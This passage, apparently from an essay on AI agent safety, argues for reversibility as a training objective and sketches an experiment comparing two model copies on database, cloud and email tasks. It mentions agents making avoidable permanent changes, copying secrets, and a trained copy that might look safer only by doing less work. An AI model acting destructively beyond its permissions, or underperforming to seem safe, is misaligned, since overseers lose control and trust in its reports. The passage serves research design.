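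On balance, reversibility seems worth adding as an explicit training objective if it only decides between ways of completing the task, and if a separate objective covers disclosure. The objections mostly concern cruder versions, and the local check takes little effort. How much the objective would help is unknown because no one has published a direct test. A company could train two copies of a model identically, except that one also loses reward for avoidable permanent changes to files. It could then give both copies tasks involving databases, cloud accounts and email, which the extra training did not cover, with working snapshots in half of the runs. The company would have to count finished tasks, requests for approval and new copies of secrets as well as lost data, since the copy with the extra training could lose less data simply by doing less work.
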